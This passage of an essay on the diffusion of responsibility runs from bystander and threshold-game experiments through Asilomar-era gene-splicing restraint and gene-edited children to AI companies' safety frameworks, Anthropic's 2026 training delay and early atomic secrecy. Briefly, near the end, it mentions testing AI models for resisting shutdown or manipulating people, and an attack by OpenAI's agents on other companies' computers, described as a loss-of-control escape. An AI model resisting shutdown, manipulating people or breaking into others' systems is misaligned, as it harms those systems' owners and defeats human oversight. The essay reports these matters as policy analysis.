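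In the larger groups, players with a small advantage were not more likely to act. When one player in five had to give up 40 points to act and the others had to give up 50, 70% of students in the stronger position held back, compared with 44% of those in the weaker one. An actor who is clearly better placed than the rest may therefore take responsibility for a risk without being formally assigned it, but a slight advantage among many similar companies is unlikely to have that effect.

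### Bystanders on an intercom and in the street

Diekmann offered his game as an account of diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968) had demonstrated in New York. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, they recruited 72 students to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One was of a student who said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not find out whether anyone else was fetching help.

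Of the students who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before his microphone cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and to 31% among those who believed four others were. Those who held back were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether he was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to respond. They argued that when others are present, people share both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and anyone can assume that somebody else has already acted.

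These figures are for individuals, and a victim mostly cares whether anyone helps. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one will is 84%, practically the same as with one person who has an 85% chance. With five listeners, though, help takes longer to come. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had no chance.

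Help is more reliable in real public conflicts. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 of them in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, from heated arguments to serious violence. An average of 16 bystanders were present, and in 91% of the conflicts at least one of them tried to calm things down or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about a tenth. The study counted even a soothing gesture as help, and the cameras covered busy city centres. It did not test whether each individual was less willing to help in a crowd, but it shows that greater numbers can more than make up for any such reluctance. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* likewise argues that the volunteer's dilemma's prediction of more failures in larger groups lacks empirical support.

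The difference between the two settings is probably what bystanders can see. In a street, everyone can see the fight and whether anybody has stepped in. The students on the intercom could hear the emergency but not the response. People who hear a warning about a new technology are more like the students, because a minister or a rival company cannot easily tell what a laboratory is doing about a danger, and may assume that the experts are dealing with it. The delay can also be much longer than two minutes, since a government can spend years waiting for somebody else to regulate.

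### When everyone has to pay

One person can get a blocked road cleared with a phone call, but preventing many other harms takes contributions from a whole group. *The collective-risk social dilemma* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on this problem with thirty groups of six students. Each student received €40 and in each of ten rounds could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group collected €120, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability the experimenters had announced beforehand.

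Half of the groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. At 10%, paying nothing made sense for a selfish player, who could expect to keep €36 that way and €20 by paying a fair share. At 90%, the amounts were €4 and €20, so paying was clearly worthwhile if the others paid too, yet half of the groups still missed the target. Someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely may therefore refuse to contribute without being lazy or in denial, and experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

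Another kind of uncertainty is more damaging. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool, and every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the players each proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

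In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Some groups instead knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, others knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips, and the rest knew neither exactly.

| What the players knew | Average proposed target | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
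| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold at which the danger began, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Players who did not know it set more ambitious targets, and at least three-quarters of them then bought less than they had promised.

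If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips, a player who buys fewer makes the whole group miss it and loses €15 herself. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each expensive chip bought in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and every chip also pays her 5 cents, so she gets back 20 cents for her euro. She is therefore better off not buying, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together and all of them would be better off if everyone bought.

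Narrowing the uncertainty about a threshold helps only when little uncertainty remains. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, groups of six played ten rounds, and some received a warning halfway through that narrowed down where the threshold lay. At a threshold of $120, 30% of groups without a warning would have escaped the loss, compared with 40% after a vague warning, 70% after a precise one and 90% when groups knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups per condition, the gap between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. Even after the precise warning, only two of the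 ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them completely safe.

Students playing for small sums are a rough guide to how companies and states behave, because companies and states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish those who break their word. The result still bears on the AI warnings of 2023 to 2026. Most stressed how bad the outcome could be, but none could state the level of capability at which control would be lost, or how much safety work would be enough. On this evidence, making the harm sound worse would help little, but an agreed line that developers must not cross might help a lot. An agreed line is still weaker than a discovered one. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries adopted a limit of two degrees of warming in 2009 and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. They recommend changing the incentives instead, for example by restricting trade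 with countries that stay outside a treaty.

### Many hands

The players in these games knew they were players, but people in a large organisation may not realise that a risk is theirs to deal with. Afterwards, it may be impossible to establish that it was.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contributed to it. He rejected the common answers of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the outcome, and blaming everyone involved, which ignores differences between individuals. He wanted to judge each official by what he or she had contributed and could have known. His argument concerns responsibility for past decisions, but the problem also affects prevention, because an official who expects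 no blame has one less reason to step in.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software was one cause among several, because the designers had also left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the first reports. Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable in such cases:

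- **Many hands.** Teams build software, often out of parts that other people wrote, and it then runs on machines that somebody else made and operates.
- **Bugs.** Programmers regard errors as inevitable, so the harm that an error causes looks like bad luck.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Staff can blame the machine for a decision, and the customer has no easy way to find the person behind it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim full property rights in their software while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

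Nissenbaum returned to the list with A. Feder Cooper and two other colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They argue that machine learning raises all four barriers by making it harder to see who was responsible and what counts as a fault. More hands are involved. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists product designers, software engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists, all working on a process that keeps changing. Bugs also become harder to identify. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, somebody can look for the defect, but developers expect a statistical model to be wrong some of the time, so an individual mistake may not count as a defect.

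Another, simpler mechanism is that when software replaces a group of workers, their responsibility can disappear along with their jobs. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which contains a later version of the argument, describes the result as a growing number of harmful outcomes "for which no one answers". Cooper and colleagues trace the barriers to how companies make software and how institutions adopt it, both of which people could change, rather than to anything inherent in computers.

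In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found the same problem among the people who write the code. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines, which typically ask engineers to consider how their systems might do harm. Many of the engineers did not think this was within their power or part of their job. They worked on modules, pieces of software that others would combine into a product, and tended to see the ethical work as the responsibility of whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

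Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is or how much harm it causes. The attitude can also be justified. The developer of a general face recognition tool may have no idea who will use it, and van de Poel and Sand would not assign a duty to somebody who knows no feasible way to carry it out. But even if every engineer is right about the limits of their own position, the finished product can reach the public without anyone having examined it as a whole. Asking each engineer to be more conscientious does not fix that, because somebody needs the specific job of checking what happens when the parts are combined.

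In the 1980s the German sociologist Ulrich Beck described a similar pattern in whole societies, which he called "organised irresponsibility". Modern states have ministries, courts and safety rules for industrial hazards, but he argued that these institutions regularly fail to hold anyone to account because they look for one culprit and a provable chain of cause and effect. One of his examples was a Bavarian glass factory whose lead and arsenic dust visibly settled on the surrounding town. Other glassworks nearby emitted the same substances, so it was hard to prove which of them had caused the damage. Under such rules, the more polluters there are, the safer each one is from prosecution. Beck's claim is broader than his evidence, since some governments have dealt with hazards that had many sources. But he identified a danger that the games miss, that a full set of responsible institutions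 can lead everyone to believe someone is responsible for a risk when no one is.

### Two first choices

If diffusion is the problem, the obvious cure is to decide who should be responsible. The Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to a collective decision by experts. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. They rated seven kinds of actor:

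- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialised AI
- deployers
- providers of infrastructure, such as computing power and data
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- people whom AI affects without their using it

Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors shared the highest ratings for responsibility, while AI users were among the most exposed. Infrastructure providers were rated low on both responsibility and exposure. Saeri and colleagues regard this gap between who is exposed and who is responsible as normal, and compare it to airline passengers, who do not inspect aircraft. In aviation, though, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers and regulators strong reasons to protect passengers. For AI, such mechanisms are new or missing.

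The panel rated how responsible each kind of actor is for each risk, but not who should act first. The experts scored the actors separately, so two could receive the top score of five for the same risk, and nobody had to say what either should do if the other did nothing. Because a single score combined duty, capability and causal influence, a company might get a five for causing a risk and a government might get one for having a duty to stop it. Few participants were rating their own kind of organization. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies and twelve for governments.

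In the volunteer's dilemma, someone is more likely to act when two actors are equally responsible than when five are, but less likely than when only one is. With c/b at 0.5, neither actor acts in a quarter of such pairs. The real number of actors is far higher than two. "Developers" covers several competing companies, and "governance actors" covers every state, regulator and standards body, so choosing these two categories leaves the dilemma in place within each.

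There is still a good argument for sharing responsibility. Saeri and colleagues compare it to defence in depth, in which each layer of protection catches what the others miss. This requires each layer to work independently, and the layers should not fail for the same reason. The study gives reason to doubt the second condition. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, and it also gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation in place of law. Developers and governments, the two actors with the most responsibility, could then weaken together, and the shared responsibility could become what the study calls an "accountability sink", where nobody is responsible.

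Dividing the work by task would help more than ranking the actors. A developer is well placed to test its own models and publish what it finds, because it needs no one's permission and can do so at lower cost than an outsider. It cannot require its rivals to do the same, but a government can. When a developer waits for a law before it tests, and a government waits for the industry to agree before it legislates, each delays work it could start itself. In 2026 the exchanges between AI laboratories and Washington were largely about this problem.

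The experts disagreed about who bears the most responsibility. One wrote that governance actors bear even more than companies, because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". Another wanted the emphasis on the "upstream" companies that build the models, as with social media platforms and misinformation. A third thought that users should answer for bias more than developers do, because if the law blamed knife manufacturers for every stabbing, they would end up making blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, so more data would not resolve them. Someone with authority has to decide who is responsible, and for most of these risks that means a government, which is also one of the two candidates.

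## Scientists and developers restraining themselves

The people who build a technology can hold back before a law requires it. Whether their restraint lasts depends on who stops, who checks that they have stopped, and what anyone who continues could gain. The best-known example is that of molecular biologists in the 1970s.

### From one halted experiment to a general pause

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. She planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a widely used laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The following June she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria would spread a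 cancer-causing gene among people and insisted to Berg that the work stop. Mertz told Berg she would not continue. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Pollack had nothing to lose by objecting. He later said he would probably have explained the worry away if his own work had been affected, as Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*. Berg also noticed that colleagues who agreed that other people's experiments might be dangerous tended to think their own were safe.

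Berg's decision did little to protect the public while other laboratories could still go ahead. In the summer of 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog genes into bacteria. Researchers elsewhere began asking for the plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into a bacterium. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier.

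That summer scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, and in July 1974 its eleven members published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in a broader class of experiments that would put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international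 meeting early the next year.

Some scientists protested and nobody inspected laboratories, but Grace and the National Library of Medicine conclude that everyone observed the pause. The committee had asked for little, partly to make agreement more likely. Cohen and Boyer, who had as much to gain from the technique as anyone, had signed. The pause was also expected to be short, because the meeting was only seven months away. A researcher who broke it would have gained only a brief lead and could hardly have published the result without admitting how he got it.

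The pause covered experiments but not commercial activity. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. The university argued that a patent would help it control how safely others used the techniques, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

### Precautions matched to the hazard

The participants met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, as long as the containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and described four levels of containment.

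| Estimated risk | When the level applied | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists could assess the hazard accurately and expected very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The experiment made a new kind of organism that was unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
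| Moderate | The new organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Berg and colleagues trusted biological barriers more than rooms and equipment, which were meant to be the second safeguard. The biological barriers were bacteria too delicate to live outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not move to other hosts. During the meeting, the participants realised that geneticists could build such strains, which might make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They agreed to share the strains freely. Until better containment existed, they ruled out any work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and any culture of more than ten litres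 that could make a harmful product.

The participants reached agreement under some pressure. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might have to pay if the research injured someone, and Grace reports that the talk frightened many listeners into wanting recommendations by morning. The organisers had intended to publish their report without a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the report overwhelmingly. James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Cohen voted against it.

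The NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, issued in June 1976, and described them as stricter than what the scientists had proposed (NIH, 1976). Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each permitted experiment had a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, tests in animals had to confirm this. By January 1977 the NIH had approved one disabled strain of *E. coli* for EK2 work and had received no candidates for EK3. Grace notes that the disabled bacteria were hardier than their makers had believed.

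Scientists who ignored these rules could lose their grants, and the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the country. At first the rules bound only the NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how the other federal agencies that funded or regulated such research agreed to require compliance too. Each institution also had to have a biohazard committee to oversee the work on site. Congress debated binding controls but never passed any.

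Compliance was good, though not perfect. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the gene for insulin. They were academics subject to a funder's rules, but they were competing for an unusually valuable prize.

### The dispute in Cambridge

Nobody had consulted the people who lived next to the laboratories. In February 1976, Harvard University announced in the classified pages of a local newspaper that it would hold a meeting about a new P3 laboratory, but did not mention recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how some Harvard biologists objected, and how a newspaper story about the plan reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Vellucci enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He also represented people who lived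 close to factories and had rarely had a say in where employers built them.

Vellucci held public hearings and asked whether the work would be safer in an isolated part of the country. That summer the city council stopped all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge for three months and appointed a review board of citizens, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board reported in January 1977 and did not recommend a general ban. On its advice, the city made the NIH guidelines legally binding, prohibited P4 work, and set up a committee to supervise the universities' own committees. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed.

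The ordinance mattered more once companies arrived, because they took no NIH money. Grace finds that companies apparently always followed the guidelines anyway, because of social pressure and because they could afford to. Scheffler adds a commercial motive. The biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 despite its strict rules, both to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and because the political fight there was over. It then helped the city extend the ordinance to large-scale production. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but met 200 worried residents and a city government considering a ban. It moved into a Boston hospital complex and then, in 1982, to Cambridge.

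Companies soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use, so scientists' restraint applied mainly to the early, academic phase. In Greater Boston, city governments took responsibility for much of what followed, and by 2024 ninety communities there had their own regulations.

### Why the restraint held

The pause and the guidelines held for somewhat different reasons. The pause worked without enforcement in a small field where most of the people involved knew one another and nobody yet had a product to sell. The British astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that such a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because competition is more intense. The guidelines lasted for years and had to restrain many more people, so the NIH's control of funding probably mattered more.

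Both also depended on a remedy being available. A biologist in 1975 who agreed to use weaker bacteria and an airlock could still do most of the research, and pausing an experiment for seven months is much easier than abandoning a field. Fear of regulation also helped, since many participants expected Congress to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

It is less certain that the restraint prevented any harm, since nobody can show that the guidelines prevented an outbreak. Within a few years the dangers had proved minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Grace concludes that the feared hazards were close to non-existent. The guidelines did reduce exposure by preventing some experiments, and chemists who had moved into biology and treated microbes like ordinary reagents learned safe handling from them.

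The biologists also never faced the harder choice of whether to give up much of their research indefinitely on evidence that suggested serious danger but did not prove it. Grace doubts that they would have given it up, because many wanted to avoid outside control, and some believed on principle that nobody should limit science.

### Who got to define the problem

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science and society, regard Asilomar as a poor model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with Krishanu Saha, they argued that the scientists narrowed the question to laboratory safety, on which they were the experts, and so kept control of the answer. The organisers did exclude biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that the public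 must take part in such decisions. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own.

Berg and Baltimore accept that the conference's focus was narrow and think it succeeded for that reason, since scientists can settle a question about bacteria in a few days but not one about what kinds of people should exist. The usual defence of Asilomar is that the hazard proved small, so letting the scientists decide did no harm. Watson, who went further, came to regret supporting the moratorium and spent years campaigning against legislation, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts.

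The hazard proved to be small, which rebuts the charge that the scientists overlooked a danger in their laboratories. But nobody knew how large it was in 1975, so it is still an open question who should have decided then. What happened in Cambridge also weakens the case for leaving the public out. Scientists feared that laypeople would panic and shut down research, but a board of laypeople studied the subject for months and let most of the research continue.

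### Gene-edited children

Forty years later some of the same people tried the approach again. Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley biochemist, had helped develop CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool. In spring 2015 she and 17 colleagues, including Berg and Baltimore, published a statement in *Science* about editing the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos, whose genes pass to later generations. They strongly discouraged anyone from doing this in patients while scientists and the public discussed the consequences. That December the organisers of an international summit added that going ahead would be irresponsible until the procedure was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

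In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents and practised medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

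Almost everyone in the field had held back, but one defector, He Jiankui, was enough for the restraint to fail. He needed no money from the funders who supported the 2015 statement, and the work took only ordinary fertility-clinic methods and a tool that many laboratories owned. Being first might have made him famous. The signatories could not monitor him and had nothing to withhold from him. He was imprisoned only after the three children with edited genomes had been born. China, where he did the work, has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo, so the state can now enforce the prohibition there.

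### Mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror bacteria", in which these would be reversed. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and crops. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for any attempt.

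Some of the scientists gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and dropped the project. Philanthropic funders then supported a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to bring researchers together. Scientists discussed the danger at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester in 2025, but found it harder to agree on how early in the research to stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help chemists make long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium.

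The case of mirror cells looks more like 1974 than 2018. The work is difficult and expensive, few laboratories could attempt it, and most of those depend on grants. The warning also came long before anyone could profit from ignoring it. No one knows whether the restraint will hold once a mirror cell becomes feasible, but funders have about ten years to write their refusal to support the work into their rules.

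### Safety promises by AI companies

AI developers began writing rules for themselves in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In these safety frameworks, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic based its levels loosely on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which are closely related to the NIH's P1 to P4.

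At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company would specify in its framework which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

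METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure only the documents, and a careful company might write a poor one. But if the rules are vague, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has followed them.

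Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it had kept them.

Companies can change the safety rules they set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding tests for models that could manipulate people on a large scale or resist being shut down.

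Both rules were loosened because of the competitive pressure that employees of AI companies described in their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made part of their restraint depend on what their competitors did. Such a promise is reasonable for each company, but it stops restraining them when competition becomes most dangerous.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

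Four months after the employees' statement, Anthropic did slow down alone, though only slightly. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing new models to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

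Amodei called the six-week postponement substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how long it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days but thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic postponed only one stage of work on one model, and its researchers can keep improving their methods with help from the models they already have.

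Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's steps. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable. He estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would spend the wait working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both results depend on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so they do not confirm each other.

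Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) concludes that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. That is a fair comment on speed, but Anthropic gave better security and alignment as its main reasons for the delay, and the forecasts do not measure either. A six-week delay would be worthwhile if it stopped a thief from copying the model, even if later models arrived almost on schedule.

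Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the time is being used that way. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would reveal it if the pause were a sham. The evaluators now working inside the company may be better able to tell, because a large training run uses so much computing power that it is hard to hide from someone with access to the records.

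Amodei hopes that such steps will spread. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff and its rivals copy it to compete. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest. Berg's colleagues similarly followed his example once he had stopped and explained why. But Berg did not need to lead his field for others to listen, whereas Amodei believes that a company has more influence when it is ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that a company racing to stay ahead also makes everyone else race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he considers this a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are far from good enough. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, so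 they disagree mainly about which effect is larger.

### Which conditions of 1975 hold for AI

The similarity that most favours self-restraint is the small number of actors. A handful of companies train the most capable models, probably fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes in 1974, and their leaders know one another. But some are in China, where an agreement among American developers has no force, and all the companies have thousands of employees and large investors to satisfy. Developers also face the threat of outside control, as the gene-splicing researchers did. There are state laws and federal proposals, and in September 2026 several developers signed a voluntary White House accord.

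Commercial pressure is much stronger now than it was for biologists in 1974, who had no products and few investors. The worst breach of their rules came when a valuable drug was within reach. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, whatever caused the rise, but they might react differently to a two-year delay.

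AI also has no equivalent of the NIH. Developers pay for their research from revenue and investment, so no single funder can make safety a condition of the work. Investors could in theory demand it, but they would risk their own returns, whereas the NIH lost nothing by refusing a grant. The role could fall to a government that licenses large training runs, or perhaps to the few companies that supply the chips, but developers would then no longer be restraining themselves.

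The biologists' greatest advantage was knowing roughly what a safe experiment looked like. AI developers have partial equivalents for some risks, such as filters against misuse and better protection against theft, but not for loss of control. The attack by OpenAI's agents on other companies' computers was the kind of escape that the biologists had weakened their bacteria to prevent. The 1974 pause could end after seven months because the scientists had found safeguards they were willing to rely on. Developers who paused AI today could not say what they would need to find before starting again.

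## Governments taking charge: atomic weapons and the ozone layer

A government can license, fine and prohibit, so it can constrain people who would ignore a voluntary pause. It may also want the dangerous technology for itself. Governments took charge of atomic weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals after scientists warned about them. Countries have almost ended the uses they agreed to control of those chemicals, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

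### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release more than one new neutron, each of those could break up another atom, and the energy released would grow explosively. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

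After chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish anything about the neutrons this released. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and as with the gene-edited children, one refusal was enough to defeat the restraint. The group published its measurements in March and April 1939. Within days of the second paper, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

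American physicists did organise censorship in 1940, when the war had made them more willing to agree to it, and journals began holding back papers on fission. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

By then Szilard had also turned to the government. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that Germany might build a uranium bomb and urging the government to support American research. According to Posner, the reasoning was simply that if the Allies won the race, they would win the war sooner and save lives. The government therefore took charge of the atomic bomb at the scientists' request, to build it.

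### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 Germany was defeated, and some scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were asking what would follow the bomb's first use. A committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report for Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 11 June.

Franck's committee predicted that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy or by buying up the world's uranium. The basic science was widely known, and the Soviet Union had able physicists and a vast territory to search for ore. Other countries might need three or four years to catch up. A nuclear arms race would then leave the United States especially exposed, because its people and industry were crowded into a few large cities. The only protection was an international agreement, which would require trust that a surprise attack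 on Japan would destroy.

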